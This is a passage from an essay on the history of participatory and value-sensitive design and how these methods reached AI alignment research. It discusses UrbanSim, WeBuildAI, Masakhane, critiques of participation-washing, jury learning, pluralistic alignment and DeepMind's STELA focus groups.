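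People choose from a collection of indicators, which are measurements of the simulated future. Someone who cares about the countryside can look up how many acres of rural land the simulation predicts will become urban each year, and someone who cares about transport can compare the shares of trips by car and by transit. The designers also published the source code and checked the simulation against history by giving it 1980 data for Eugene and Springfield, Oregon, and running it forward to 1994. Its forecast of where jobs would be had a correlation of 0.917 with the actual pattern, measured over a radius of one 150-metre grid cell.

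UrbanSim's design is close to a pluralistic AI system with fixed limits, in which the developer commits to a few values and leaves users free to apply their own within those limits. UrbanSim is steerable, in the sense Sorensen and colleagues later introduced, because each user can evaluate the same simulated future from a different perspective.

But UrbanSim's designers had an easier task than a chatbot's developers. Their three commitments governed how the simulator worked and did not limit what residents could conclude from it. The simulator also didn't need to recommend anything, since elected officials would make the decisions. Borning and colleagues say they rely on a legitimate democratic process, and that UrbanSim could not repair a fundamentally flawed one. A chatbot's developers have no council to decide how it should answer when someone asks whether the city should build a freeway.

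Even UrbanSim's openness to every value depended on someone's judgement, because a value could affect the comparison only if the program had an indicator for it. To model walking, the designers needed a finer spatial grid than cars alone would have required. They justified the finer grid partly by fairness between modes of transport and partly by the democratic importance of answering questions that matter to "a significant number of stakeholders". This closely resembles the test for reasonable answers in Overton pluralism, where a view can qualify if a significant part of the population would agree with it. In both cases someone has to decide how many people are significant. UrbanSim's designers made their decisions easy to revise by storing the program's results in a database, from which anyone with the right skills could quickly produce new indicators.

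### The difference from participatory design

Borning and colleagues used UrbanSim to explain how value-sensitive design differed from participatory design. Participatory designers had traditionally considered the workers and managers of one organisation, which for UrbanSim would have meant the regional planning agencies. Value-sensitive designers would add residents, voters, neighbourhood associations and advocacy groups from the start. They would also consider all values with moral import, whereas participatory design, as Friedman and colleagues describe it, focuses on participation and democracy.

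The second contrast is a little unfair to the Scandinavian projects. The repair workers at Örebro fought deskilling as well as exclusion, and UTOPIA's full name referred to the quality of work. But participatory designers expected workers to raise such concerns themselves, while value-sensitive designers are supposed to look for them even if nobody raises them.

The two methods also rely on different sources of authority. Borning and colleagues observe that participatory design originally rested on codetermination laws and a fairly homogeneous culture. Value-sensitive design, their own method, "ultimately rests on an appeal to the standing of the values at stake", with support from psychological research on how people understand those values. Some Scandinavians told them the method had an American flavour, perhaps because it spells out commitments that Scandinavians would take for granted.

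The appeal had worked for UrbanSim, since hardly anyone would openly argue for a biased or unaccountable simulator. The researchers admitted that elsewhere it might "run hard against the realities of economic and political power". They hoped that the method would then give citizens' groups, parties and government agencies something to use. For example, if a standards committee claims that a protocol with poor privacy is the only reasonable option, a designer can show it a better one. This gives the designer real influence, but the committee can still say no, and the designer has nothing like the Swedish unions' right to negotiate.

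### Are some values universal?

Value-sensitive design depends on the standing of certain values, which Friedman and colleagues base on the proposition that "certain values are universally held", although their expression varies with culture and period. Inuit families living in an igloo, for example, have no separate rooms, but they have conventions that give them some privacy. The more concretely one describes a value, the more variation one finds. Friedman and colleagues claim universality only for certain values, and they call the claim "an empirical proposition", based on psychological and anthropological data, and "not a philosophical one".

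If anthropologists found privacy in every culture, that would be an empirical fact about what people value, and the same paper warns that "is" does not imply "ought". Universal agreement therefore can't by itself show that designers should protect privacy. To show that, they need something like the philosophical claim Friedman and Kahn made in 2003, that the values in question have "moral epistemic standing independent of whether a particular person or a group upholds" them (quoted in Yetim, 2011, *Bringing Discourse Ethics to Value Sensitive Design*).

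The empirical claim is also disputed. Saab argued in 2008 that privacy and autonomy belong to individualist cultures and that collectivist cultures prize values such as group cohesion instead, though he said his model needed further validation. A defender of the claim could define privacy abstractly enough to cover both the igloo and the office door. I don't think that would help designers much, since the men and women who crossed the same plaza differed about the cameras, and a designer can't settle that disagreement by learning that everyone values privacy in some form.

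Some of the sharpest criticism came from Borning, who had co-written the 2006 paper, and Michael Muller. In *Next steps for value sensitive design*, Borning and Muller (2012) argued that the theory "overclaims in a number of key respects" and that this had held back its adoption. They pointed out that people who believe in universal values have sometimes come to see their own group as the keeper of those values and imposed them on others. Appealing to evidence gives limited protection, because people have also used supposedly scientific findings to defend abuses. Borning and Muller proposed that the method should take no position on whether values are universal and leave each project's researchers to defend their own position.

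This argument is about the misuse of a belief in universal values and doesn't show that the belief is false. But the method loses little by the revision. The cookies team took its criteria from research ethics, and UrbanSim's designers chose commitments that suited public planning. Neither project had to assume that all cultures agree. That assumption matters more when designers want to apply one standard to people who reject it, and they then need the philosophical claim that some values are universal anyway.

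Borning and Muller also wanted publications to give participants a stronger voice. They recommended quoting participants directly, because researchers who only summarise what people told them may report their own thoughts as the participants'. They asked researchers to say who they are, instead of writing as an anonymous "we", so that readers can judge how the researchers' backgrounds affected what they noticed.

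### Lists that come before fieldwork

The 2006 paper includes a table of thirteen values that often matter in system design, including privacy, trust, courtesy and calmness. In 2009, Le Dantec, Poole and Wyche objected to an earlier list of this kind. In a passage that Yetim quotes, they complained that designers were "refining system design around a set of preconceived values" and then using fieldwork to check the list, when they should have been finding out which values were present. They also complained that the method gave no guidance on which empirical techniques to use.

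Le Dantec and colleagues wanted fieldwork to come first, and supported their case with three studies that used photo elicitation, in which people discuss photographs with a researcher and help steer the interview. In a 2011 study, Pommeranz and colleagues compared this technique with a standard values questionnaire and with asking people to tag photographs. The photo interviews produced fuller descriptions, tied more closely to people's situations, but did not reveal how values affected decisions and trade-offs, which designers most need to know when values conflict.

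Defenders of the method had several replies. Friedman and colleagues had called their table a heuristic and "definitely not intended as a complete list". Yetim noted that designers could begin with any kind of investigation, and that some had begun with fieldwork or the technology. Borning and Muller added that Le Dantec and colleagues had themselves begun with a conceptual decision when they chose homeless people as a group worth studying. A list can also remind designers of concerns they would otherwise miss, as long as readers know that Western, upper-middle-class academics wrote it.

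These replies show that the method permits open-ended fieldwork, but the complaint was about how designers used the method, and the cookies case supports that complaint. Later versions moved closer to the critics' position. Friedman's laboratory produced a set of 32 cards with prompts for discussion, four of them blank so that designers could add their own. In Northeastern University's *VSD in Practice*, a teaching version of the method, designers elicit values from stakeholders before defining them, although they clarify which values the project will support before doing either.

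### Calls for an ethical theory

Some critics thought value-sensitive design committed designers to too much, but others objected that it gave them too little ethical guidance. Albrechtslund argued in 2007 that without an explicit ethical theory, designers could use the method to support harmful values, even those of Nazism. Manders-Huits argued in 2011 that it gave designers no way to tell genuine moral values from people's preferences and whims. If a value is whatever people consider important in life, a designer needs some further reason to put a patient's privacy above a doctor's taste in screen colours.

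In 2003, Friedman and Kahn argued that designers must attend to values that rest on theories of moral obligation, such as not deceiving people. Designers may also attend to values such as warmth and friendliness, which make someone a better person but aren't obligatory. This distinction rules out a design based on Nazi values, but it doesn't settle a conflict between two obligations.

Yetim proposed to fill the gap with Jürgen Habermas's discourse ethics, which holds that a norm is valid only if everyone it affects could approve it as a participant in a reasoned discussion. On this view, designers can't establish what is just by consulting the philosophical literature on their own. Yetim found that UrbanSim fell short of this standard because its designers chose the built-in moral values themselves, although they wanted to support public deliberation and had drawn on Habermas. Residents could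 use the finished program to argue about a plan for their region, but the method gave them no comparable opportunity to argue about its built-in values.

Yetim accepts that an ideal discussion would require unlimited time, full information and freedom from coercion, so designers can only approximate it. Approximating it is harder for a system like UrbanSim, whose stakeholders include people not yet born. Other researchers have adopted theories suited to a particular field, such as care ethics for healthcare robots and just-war theory for weapons systems. Either way, someone has to choose the theory, and people disagree about moral theories at least as much as about lists of values.

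### Designing without a vote

A workplace project from 2007 shows that designers can follow much of the method without sharing any decisions. Miller, Friedman and colleagues were developing a knowledge-sharing system for a company's software engineers. According to Yetim, participation remained limited because management did not value participatory design for this project, but the researchers did survey the stakeholders about the benefits and harms they expected.

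They sorted the answers into "value dams", features that even a small group strongly opposed, and "value flows", features that many people wanted. At least 11% of respondents strongly agreed that logging their searches and queries would compromise their privacy, so both kinds of logging counted as dams. Reports of usage and rankings counted as flows, because 76% wanted to know how often colleagues used their contributions and 65% wanted to know how colleagues ranked those contributions. The designers therefore recorded how often people used each piece of code and let them rank contributions, but did not record who had searched for what.

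This protected the minority better than a majority vote, which 11% would lose. But the researchers set the threshold for a dam, and Yetim asks who should have that authority. He also asks what happens when respondents misunderstand a feature, and why the designers didn't let people discuss alternatives that might have satisfied everyone.

The designers could proceed this way because the method doesn't make a value's importance depend on anyone's approval. If privacy matters morally whether or not a particular group upholds it, a designer can identify it from the literature, use a survey to learn what threatens it, and build in a safeguard. The people surveyed supply evidence, and the designer decides what follows from it. This partly answers the knowledge argument, and also the justice argument, because designers have to look for the people a system might harm. But value-sensitive design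 doesn't guarantee those people the say that the justice argument calls for, or the degree of control that the power argument requires. Borning and Muller recommended that projects consider explicit commitments to co-design and power-sharing, but left the decision to the researchers. Delft Design for Values (2024) also warns that using the method does not necessarily make a design epistemically just, meaning fair to people as sources of knowledge.

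Considering people without giving them a vote does help those who can't take part. Future residents of a region can't attend a workshop, and Friedman and colleagues ask designers to find advocates for children and others who can't represent themselves. The people crossing the plaza were unlikely to attend a workshop either, since they didn't know they were on a screen. The designers learned of their objections only because the researchers went out and asked them.

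## Participation reaches machine learning, 2018–2023

Machine learning seemed to offer an alternative to having designers survey people and then decide for them. A system that learns from examples can learn from the choices of the people it affects, so their judgements might directly determine its behaviour. Growing evidence that such systems harmed already disadvantaged groups gave researchers a more urgent reason to involve the people affected.

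### Models that vote

412 Food Rescue is a Pittsburgh charity that moves surplus food from shops and canteens to pantries, shelters and similar organisations. When a donor calls, a dispatcher chooses the recipient and a volunteer drives the food there. On a busy day, each dispatcher had to place more than 100 donations, and they often chose recipients that were convenient or that they had used recently. As a result, 20% of the recipient organisations received 70% of the donations.

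The charity wanted an algorithm to spread the food more evenly. But donors are often in wealthier areas, so sending more food to poor neighbourhoods could mean longer drives for volunteers, and no calculation can determine how much extra driving is justified to reach a needier recipient.

In *WeBuildAI* (2019), Lee, Kusbit and colleagues put that question to the people involved. Over a year, they worked with three employees, eight people from recipient organisations, six donors and six volunteers, counting one couple as a single volunteer. The algorithm would consider eight factors, such as travel time, the local poverty rate and the number of weeks since a recipient's last donation. These factors came from earlier interviews about fair allocation, a subject Lee, Kim and Lizarondo had studied with the charity in *A Human-Centered Approach to Algorithmic Services*.

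Each participant then built a model of their own judgement. In the first session, a web page showed pairs of imaginary recipients and asked which one should get the food. One might serve 500 people in a comfortable neighbourhood ten minutes away, and the other 50 people in a very poor one forty minutes away. After 40 to 50 choices, the computer fitted a model in which participant $i$ gives a possible match $x$ the score

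$$\mu_i(x) = \beta_i^{\top} x$$

Here $x$ lists the match's values on the factors, and $\beta_i$ lists the weight the participant puts on each factor. In the model, a participant's opinion of a match varies a little around this score from one occasion to the next, so participants usually, but not always, prefer the match with the higher score. The computer searches for the weights that best account for the participant's choices.

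In the second session, participants wrote a scoring rule by hand, for example by giving more points to recipients in poorer neighbourhoods. In the third, the researchers showed them both models, labelled only X and Y, and asked which one better represented their thinking. Of the 15 people who reached this session, ten chose the fitted model and five chose their own rules. For many of the ten, the fitted model was also the more recent one, because they had answered more questions after writing their rules.

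People sometimes expressed different values under the two methods. One employee favoured poor neighbourhoods when she wrote rules, but gave more weight to travel time when she compared pairs, because the pairs reminded her of real deliveries. She chose the model fitted to her comparisons because she found it more practical. The director of a shelter and food pantry chose his own rules, although they predicted only 76% of his answers and the fitted model predicted 90%. He thought policy should rest on principles and didn't trust his case-by-case answers. If the project had used only one method, it would have recorded only one of each person's views and treated it as their preference.

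For each new donation, every participant's model ranks all the eligible recipients, and the program combines the rankings using the Borda rule, a voting method. If there are $m$ recipients, the one in position $k$ of a ranking gets $m-k$ points. Suppose one model ranks three recipients A, B, C and another ranks them B, C, A. Then A gets 2 + 0 points, B gets 1 + 2 and C gets 0 + 1, so B wins.

The participants also decided how much each group's votes should count. Their answers averaged 46% for the charity's staff, 24% for recipient organisations, 19% for volunteers and 11% for donors. Three employees shared the staff's 46%, so each had about eight times the weight of a donor. Even the donors thought donors should count least, since they have nothing to do with the food after donating it. The program shows a dispatcher the twelve highest-scoring recipients and how each group ranked them, and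 the dispatcher makes the final choice.

### What the charity and its partners got

Lee and colleagues ran the finished algorithm on 1,760 donations from 2018 and compared its choices with the dispatchers'. They measured inequality with the Gini index, which is 0 when every recipient gets the same number of donations and 100 when one recipient gets them all. The index fell from 68 under the dispatchers to 42 under the algorithm. The half of the recipients who received least got about 20% of the donations, up from 5%. The algorithm also sent food to somewhat poorer areas and shortened the median trip from 6.15 miles to 5.5.

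*The Right to AI* cites WeBuildAI as evidence that community participation can align an algorithm's outputs with local values. The test supports this claim only weakly, because the researchers compared their algorithm with busy dispatchers but not with one that engineers had designed alone. Engineers might have done as well on equality, given that choosing recipients at random lowered the index to 32. The simulation also applied only some of the practical constraints dispatchers face, and the charity had not yet used the algorithm for real deliveries.

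What the charity learned is better evidence for participation. Employees discovered that they disagreed about whether to favour large or mid-sized organisations. They had also assumed that volunteers cared most about short drives, but some volunteers' models gave recipients' needs equal weight. One employee suggested that the charity had been hearing mainly from people who complained.

Participants generally said they trusted the algorithm more because so many people had shaped it, and eight came to view the charity more sympathetically. But one volunteer trusted the charity less after she saw from the models that staff gave little weight to poverty and food access, which mattered most to her. Her reaction was at least as well informed as the others', so rising trust is a poor measure of whether participation has worked.

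The people who eat the food had no vote. The researchers explained that these clients generally knew nothing about the delivery process and that the charity had no contact details for them, so staff at the recipient organisations spoke for them. Lee and colleagues rely mainly on the knowledge argument, that people know their own needs best, and the power argument, that people who usually lack a say should have one. The project did well by the standard of the first argument but only moderately well by the second, because employees held nearly half the votes and made the final decision. The justice argument would have required a much greater effort to reach the clients.

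### Speakers who built their own translators

WeBuildAI's participants set the weights in a system that a university team designed and programmed, while participants in Masakhane, an online research community for African languages, also did the programming.

Africa has more than 2,000 living languages, but most have little text online. In May 2020, Igbo had 27 million speakers and fewer than 1,500 Wikipedia articles, while Luo had 4.2 million speakers and no articles. In *Participatory Research for Low-resourced Machine Translation*, Nekoto, Marivate and colleagues (2020) argued that outsiders could not solve the problem alone. A translation system depends on people who write texts, translate them, select the data, train the model and judge its output. If the people selecting the data can't read the language, they may miss faulty spelling or mismatched sentences, and may not know where to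 look for more text. Evaluators who can't read it have to trust automatic scores. Yet African institutions made up only five of the 2,695 affiliations listed at the field's five major conferences in 2018.

According to *Masakhane* (2020), an early paper by the community, the project began at the 2019 Deep Learning Indaba, a machine-learning school. Anyone could join, without qualifications or a fixed role. Members met online every week, voted on the agenda and learned to train models from tutorials that used Google's computers. Someone who joined to get school materials in their own language could end up building the system to translate them. Researchers from other continents joined as mentors and learned about the languages in return.

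*Lanfrica* (2020) reports that by February 2020, more than 25 contributors had published translation results for over 29 African languages. Within about a year of its start, the community had grown to more than 400 people from at least 20 countries. It had produced benchmarks, or reference results for later systems to beat, for more than 30 languages, and speakers had checked the translations for a third of them. The community's papers list a symbol meaning "for all" as first author, to represent everyone who took part.

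This is about the strongest form of the knowledge argument. A fluent speaker can tell at once whether a translation is right, while an outsider would have to learn the language first. Nekoto and colleagues presented the project as an experiment. They had no comparison group, but many of these languages had no earlier system to compare with. Masakhane also satisfied the power argument more fully than WeBuildAI did, because its members chose their own research questions.

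However, they lost control of the data once they published it. *Power to the People?*, which Abeba Birhane wrote with colleagues mostly from Google and DeepMind, warns that companies can build products from such open data without giving the speakers anything in return. The same paper describes a Māori project in New Zealand that dealt with this risk by keeping its data from companies. In ten days in 2018, the community recorded and annotated 300 hours of speech in te reo Māori, enough to build tools such as speech recognition. It then adopted rules under which any technology built from the recordings must primarily benefit Māori. Both communities could decide whether to share their data because their own members held it.

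### Why the most affected should lead

Under a design justice approach, the Pittsburgh project would have begun with the people who eat the food. In *Design Justice* (2020), Costanza-Chock describes an approach that is led by marginalised communities and explicitly aims to challenge structural inequalities. According to *Collaborative Book Review* (Baker, Bunting and Krishna, 2022), the book opens with Costanza-Chock's experience of going through airport body scanners as a trans femme person. The scanners' design obstructs gender non-conforming travellers and disabled people. Costanza-Chock argues more generally that designing for a supposedly universal user erases people, especially those disadvantaged in several ways at once.

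The approach grew out of a wider community of designers and activists. The Design Justice Network publishes principles that start from an observation about influence: the people whom design decisions harm most "tend to have the least influence on those decisions". The reasoning from there runs roughly as follows:

1. People whom a design harms most usually have the least influence over it.
2. Designers' good intentions don't cancel the harm, so its effect on the community should count for more than what they meant.
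3. If those people only advise, the people who already have influence can go on overlooking them.
4. So those whom the design affects most should lead.

This is the justice argument in its present form. Its proponents demand that affected people lead and not just have a say, so they also draw on the power argument. The union's two years in management's project groups at Örebro make the third step plausible.

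But the argument doesn't settle who speaks for a community. UTOPIA favoured graphic workers over typists. Leading a project also takes time, and Birhane and colleagues point out that the people whom invitations to participate miss are typically the worst-off, who may lack time, literacy or the right connections. The most advantaged members of a disadvantaged group could therefore end up leading the design process, though that may still be better than having outsiders lead it.

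Some advocates also make the practical claim, reproduced in the P2P Foundation's *Notes on Design Justice and Digital Technologies*, that the principles can lead to products that "work better for all of us, in the long run". This version of the knowledge argument could be false in a particular case without affecting the claim about justice.

### How to tell whether participation is real

As more projects called themselves participatory, critics needed ways to compare them. Many began with Sherry Arnstein's "ladder of citizen participation", which she published in 1969 to describe public planning. The lowest two of its eight rungs, manipulation and therapy, are not participation. The next three, informing, consultation and placation, are forms of tokenism, in which officials may hear people but keep the right to decide. The top three are partnership, delegated power and citizen control.

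Arnstein's ladder turns the power argument into a test by ranking projects by how much control participants have. WeBuildAI falls somewhere between placation and partnership, since the participants' models produce the shortlist but an employee can disregard it. Masakhane's members had something close to citizen control over their own research. The ladder is less helpful for judging who participates, because a project could give complete control to a group that the system hardly affects.

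Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, sorted participation by the relationship between participants and developers. Much of it is work. ImageNet, the collection of labelled pictures that helped launch modern image recognition, used photographs taken by hundreds of thousands of people. According to Birhane and colleagues, more than 49,000 paid workers in 167 countries checked and labelled them. Web users do similar work unpaid when they identify traffic lights to prove they are human. Sloane and colleagues want developers to ask for consent, offer alternatives and pay people for this work. InstructGPT's paid contractors also participated as workers.

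In participation as consultation, developers ask people for their views during short projects, which Sloane and colleagues warn can become a performance. Participation as justice means a long partnership that benefits both sides. Sloane and colleagues call it "participation-washing" to present other kinds of participation, including consultation, as if they were participation as justice. They argue from concerns about both justice and power, and they doubt that companies can practise design justice at all. A company profits from machine learning by spreading one product to new places without a matching rise in costs, but a real partnership needs new time and money in every place.

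*Power to the People?* traces the history of participation further back. In the 1920s, British colonial administrators in Africa used the authority of local chiefs to enforce colonial rules. This arrangement gave local people a part in government and made foreign rule look legitimate. Birhane and colleagues also quote a French poster from May 1968 that conjugates "to participate" for "I", "you" and "we", then ends with "they profit".

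They distinguish three aims. Some projects use participants to improve an algorithm's performance, usually through small tasks that the developers define. Their example is the Data Cards Playbook, a set of activities for documenting datasets. It can make a dataset more accurate and easier to inspect, but a better dataset can also help someone build a better refugee-tracking system. Other projects seek advice on the design process, within limits that the organisation sets. The third aim is collective exploration, which they say is rare in AI. Here a community starts from its own needs and can decide that it doesn't want the technology. The Māori project comes closest to this.

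Birhane and colleagues appeal to all three arguments, since they want participation to contribute local knowledge, empower people on the margins and reduce injustice. But they argue that citizens of a democracy have a right to determine the rules they live under, and that a company's workshop can't replace the institutions that answer to those citizens. A firm that asks 1,000 people how the police should use face recognition, for instance, learns something about their opinions but gains no authority to decide the matter.

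### Eighty projects that mostly consulted

None of these critics had counted how often projects fell short. Delgado and colleagues did so, after reviewing nine traditions that include participatory design, value-sensitive design and the mathematics of voting. They arranged participation in four modes, according to how much people can decide. Developers may:

- *consult* people, for instance by asking them to rank options;
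- *include* them in deliberation about options that someone else has drawn up;
- *collaborate* with them on creating the options;
- let them *own* the process, so that they decide how it runs as well as what comes out of it.

For each project, Delgado and colleagues asked why it involved people, what was open to change, who took part and in what form. A project can be in different modes on different questions, which makes the scheme more precise than a single ladder of participation. They intend the scheme as a description and don't claim that every project should aim for ownership. Others have since applied the modes to general-purpose models.

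They then examined 80 research papers that described participatory work on AI systems. Most of the projects had consulted people. All 80 let participants influence the user interface, but only eight let them influence the model, such as its objective or the factors it considered. Another eight involved people with the aim of shaping the system's scope and purpose. In 74 projects, the leaders chose most of the participants. Of the 68 projects that drew out people's preferences or values, 57 met the participants only once. Only three of the 80 involved a community throughout.

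Participants could not reject AI as a solution in any of the projects. That result partly reflects the sample, since researchers would have had no AI system to write about if a community had turned AI down. The search also covered mainly computing conferences, so it could have missed community projects that never produced an academic paper. The other counts are harder to attribute to the sample, because one would expect academics who call their work "participatory" to be more committed to participation than most developers.

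Several of the twelve researchers interviewed about their papers said that they had wanted to do more, but that managers' targets, short grants and academic publishing schedules had prevented it. One admitted that "participatory" often meant two hours, but thought that was better than nothing. Delgado and colleagues disagree, arguing that some participation is worse than none because it can exploit people or replace more serious efforts.

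They also worried about proxies, which stand in for the people concerned. A proxy may be a person, like a teacher who plays the part of a child, or a model trained on someone's choices. WeBuildAI used both. Staff at recipient organisations represented their clients, and each participant's model voted in that participant's place. Such a model records what someone thought at one time. One interviewee, who had built a system for allocating resources, found that many people's priorities had changed by the end of the exercise, and compared modelling them to "trying to hit a moving target". WeBuildAI's researchers planned to let people update their models, which would help if people kept coming back.

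Delgado and colleagues measure participation by how much people can decide, so their criticism is based on the power argument. By that measure, WeBuildAI was unusual because participants influenced the algorithm's objectives and most returned several times.

### Why companies held back

Most of this research came from universities, while companies were building the most influential systems. For *Going public* (2023), Groves, Peppin and colleagues interviewed nine people who worked at AI companies and three outside experts between September 2022 and January 2023. Most of the company staff were interested in participation but could describe few examples from their own workplaces. They most often mentioned consulting people outside the company, generally experts rather than members of the public.

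Groves and colleagues placed the methods their interviewees named on Arnstein's ladder, with surveys and requests for comment at the bottom, workshops and user testing in the middle, and citizens' juries and cooperatives at the top. The ranking is a useful first guess, but the method alone doesn't determine how much power people get, because a company can ignore a jury's verdict or promise in advance to follow the result of a survey.

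The interviewees gave several reasons why companies rarely used these methods:

- Participation costs time and money, and few staff had the training for it. One interviewee would have liked to do more but considered the truthfulness of language models a higher priority.
- Nobody clearly had responsibility for it. Individual employees took it up when a particular problem arose, and their companies didn't reward them for it.
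- Staff feared exploiting people. One recalled an attitude of "we talked to some Black people. And they said it's fine."
- Companies saw little benefit in publishing what they had done, which might give away commercial secrets or attract bad publicity. Other firms therefore couldn't learn from it.

The interviewee who complained about that attitude had once been told to "go back and get a different answer" from participants, a clear case of consultation after the company had already decided. Some staff believed that their companies had an obligation to involve the public, while others said that doing so improved products. Those who wanted to convince their colleagues often had to present participation as a source of revenue. The arguments from justice and power motivated many of the employees, but a version of the knowledge argument persuaded their managers. Groves and colleagues give most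 weight to justice and power, and conclude that the companies' scattered efforts gave participants no power to make decisions.

Twelve interviews can't show what a whole industry was doing, especially as the researchers had sent 47 personal invitations and some employees may have kept quiet about confidential projects. But the people who agreed to talk were more likely than their colleagues to know of participatory work, so the shortage of examples suggests that such work was rare.

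General-purpose models made participation harder. Staff on product teams said they got clear feedback when they could show people a particular product and ask about its use. One interviewee had instead gathered members of the public to discuss the benefits and harms of AI models in general. The discussion lacked focus, and the company saw no useful result. Yet several interviewees thought the spread of these models strengthened the case for consulting the public. One pointed out that people who posted something online in 2007 could not have known that a company would use it to train a model more than a decade later.

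## How participatory methods entered alignment research, 2022–2024

In December 2022, while Groves and colleagues were asking company staff why participation was rare, researchers at Google DeepMind began holding focus groups on how chatbots should behave. By the end of 2023, the DeepMind project and two others had gathered the views of more than 2,500 people.

Shared authors, citations and stated aims suggest that participatory methods reached these projects by two routes, one from software for moderating online comments and the other from the critique in *Power to the People?* by Birhane and colleagues. Such links are better evidence of influence than the projects' resemblance to participatory design, since anyone who wants to know what people think may hold a workshop without drawing on that field.

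### Juries that nobody sits on

Platforms usually filter out abusive comments by training a classifier on examples that people have labelled. Several people label each comment and the majority label is kept, so the classifier learns to ignore the minority, much as a reward model does in RLHF. Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, wanted developers to choose whose judgement counts. In the dataset they used, 17,280 people had rated 107,620 social media comments, with five people rating each comment. Raters disagreed 36% of the time about whether a comment was toxic.

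Their model predicts how each individual would rate a comment's toxicity, rather than predicting the majority's label. It learns from the text, from the groups a rater belongs to (such as race, gender and political affiliation) and from that rater's other ratings. A developer then specifies the makeup of a twelve-person jury, such as six women and six men. The program draws 100 juries that match, predicts every juror's rating on a scale from 0 to 4, and averages the ratings within each jury. The median of those averages is the verdict, and a comment counts as toxic if it scores 1 or more.

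On comments left out of training, the model's predictions of individual ratings were off by 0.61 points on average, compared with 0.90 for a standard classifier. A version given only raters' group memberships was off by 0.81, so much of the improvement came from modeling differences between members of the same group. The standard classifier did especially badly for Black raters, with an average error of 1.12, which the new model reduced to 0.65.

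Gordon and colleagues then asked moderators from Discord and Reddit to compose juries for an imaginary platform. The 16 juries suitable for analysis had 2.9 times the original dataset's share of non-White raters and 31.5 times its share of non-binary ones. These juries reversed about 14% of the standard classifier's decisions, mostly on comments that had divided the original raters more than usual.

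The "jurors" in jury learning are people who once rated a batch of comments for a different research project, and a model predicts what they would think of comments they have never read. Because they don't take part themselves, they can't discuss a case or change their minds. Gordon and colleagues cite WeBuildAI, where models also voted on people's behalf. But WeBuildAI's participants had approved their own models and helped set each group's share of the votes, whereas in jury learning the developer decides who gets the seats.

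Gordon and colleagues regard choosing the jurors as the developer's responsibility. They argue that somebody's judgement always prevails, so a deliberate choice is better than leaving it to whoever happened to label the data. They recommend that organisations publish their juries' composition, and they sketch a platform whose members agree on a jury together. They also admit that a developer who picks racist jurors will get a racist classifier, and that the technique is unlikely to change existing power structures much. So although they cite Costanza-Chock's *Design Justice* and earlier work on value-sensitive algorithm design, they adopt this literature's concern about whose views count but not its requirement that the people affected should lead.

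### Five reasons for pluralism

Mitchell Gordon, the first author of *Jury Learning*, was also one of the twelve authors of the roadmap to pluralistic alignment. In the roadmap, Sorensen and colleagues cite the earlier paper and turn its jury into a type of benchmark, or standard test for comparing models. Each juror $j_i$ gives a score to an answer $y$ to a question $x$, and a welfare function $w$ combines the scores:

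$$w(x, y) = w(j_1(x, y), \ldots, j_n(x, y))$$

The choice of $w$ determines how much one person's strong dislike of an answer matters. Sorensen and colleagues suggest a family of functions with an adjustable parameter $\alpha$:

$$w_\alpha = \left( \frac{j_1^{1-\alpha} + \cdots + j_n^{1-\alpha}}{n} \right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

With $\alpha = 0$ this is the ordinary average. As $\alpha$ rises, low scores weigh more heavily, and in the limit only the lowest score matters. At $\alpha = 1$ the formula is undefined, and the geometric mean replaces it. Suppose three jurors score one answer 9, 9 and 1, and a blander answer 6, 6 and 5. The divisive answer has the higher average, 6.3 against 5.7, but the bland one wins if only the lowest score matters.

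This makes developers state a moral choice that they would otherwise leave implicit in an average. Developers still have to choose $\alpha$ and the jurors, and how to choose a jury is a question left to future research by Sorensen and colleagues. They think such benchmarks could help make alignment more democratic, and they would like real people to check the results when developers use simulated jurors.

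Their case for pluralism as a whole rests on five reasons:

1. People will want to customise AI systems to their own uses and values, within whatever limits the developer sets.
2. Pluralism has technical benefits. It treats disagreement as information instead of noise, and may make it easier to trace a decision to its source.
3. Developers now build general-purpose systems, and a single averaged score can't show how well such a system serves different users and aims.
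4. Many modern societies value the acceptance of competing views for its own sake.
5. AI systems should reflect human diversity. Exposure to diverse ideas improves deliberation, and unfairness grows when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm.

None of the five reasons is to redistribute power. The fifth comes closest to the justice argument because it concerns unfair treatment, but it doesn't require that the people treated unfairly have a say. A developer could act on all five without inviting anyone to take part, because pluralism as Sorensen and colleagues define it depends on what a model says, not on how people made it. They suggest, for example, training models on opinion survey data, which already exists for many populations and questions, to bring the models' answers closer to a population's.

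The roadmap cites no works of participatory design or value-sensitive design. Through this line of citations, the two traditions reached pluralistic alignment indirectly, by way of *Jury Learning*. UrbanSim resembles a steerable model, but no similar line of citations connects the two.

### STELA's focus groups

The connection is easier to establish at Google DeepMind, where Shakir Mohamed, Iason Gabriel and William Isaac were among the seven people who wrote *Power to the People?* and the six who wrote *STELA* (Bergman, Marchal and colleagues, 2024). *STELA* presents a "community-centred" way of finding rules for chatbots. Bergman and colleagues write that their method rests on participatory traditions, and they credit value-sensitive design with long experience of using participation to learn what people want from technology. They also repeat the warning that companies can engage communities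 mainly to improve their own products.

Researchers asked what people from historically marginalised groups regarded as harmful in a chatbot, and how rules based on their views would differ from those developers had written.

The researchers first needed material for people to discuss. Experts on hostile speech, including journalists and civil rights lawyers, listed typical slurs and insinuations about each group, such as the suggestion that Latino people are in the United States illegally. The researchers then had Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model, write hundreds of conversations for each theme in which a user coaxes a chatbot into making such remarks. They discarded the plainly harmless and plainly vile conversations and kept borderline cases that might show where people drew the line.

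Between December 2022 and March 2023, 44 Americans took part in eight group discussions, two for each of four communities. Twelve people were in the groups for women, nine in the groups for Latino people, eleven in the groups for African Americans and twelve in the groups for Southeast Asians. They first spent about half an hour at home rating sample conversations for appropriateness and explaining their ratings. Each then joined one 90-minute video discussion with a professional moderator and three to five other people. Every participant received $150.

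The researchers sorted what people had said into themes, turned it into rules and asked experts on the communities to review them, with no final vote. Peter and Devlin (2025), in *Decentralising LLM Alignment*, object that this process left little room for conflicting views and produced rules that ignore context. One rule was that a chatbot "should not pretend to know the user personally". That may be right for a chatbot that advises voters but wrong for a video game character, two uses that Peter and Devlin contrast.

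STELA's sample conversations worked a little like UTOPIA's cardboard laser printer. People who would struggle to write a general rule about respect can often tell whether a particular reply is disrespectful and explain why. STELA may not have taken this approach from UTOPIA, since focus groups often work from examples. UTOPIA's typographers had more freedom, because they could rearrange a mock-up to show what they wanted. STELA's researchers chose the conversations and sometimes shortened them or toned them down. All of the conversations concerned harmful speech, so participants more worried about losing their jobs to a chatbot had little to react to.

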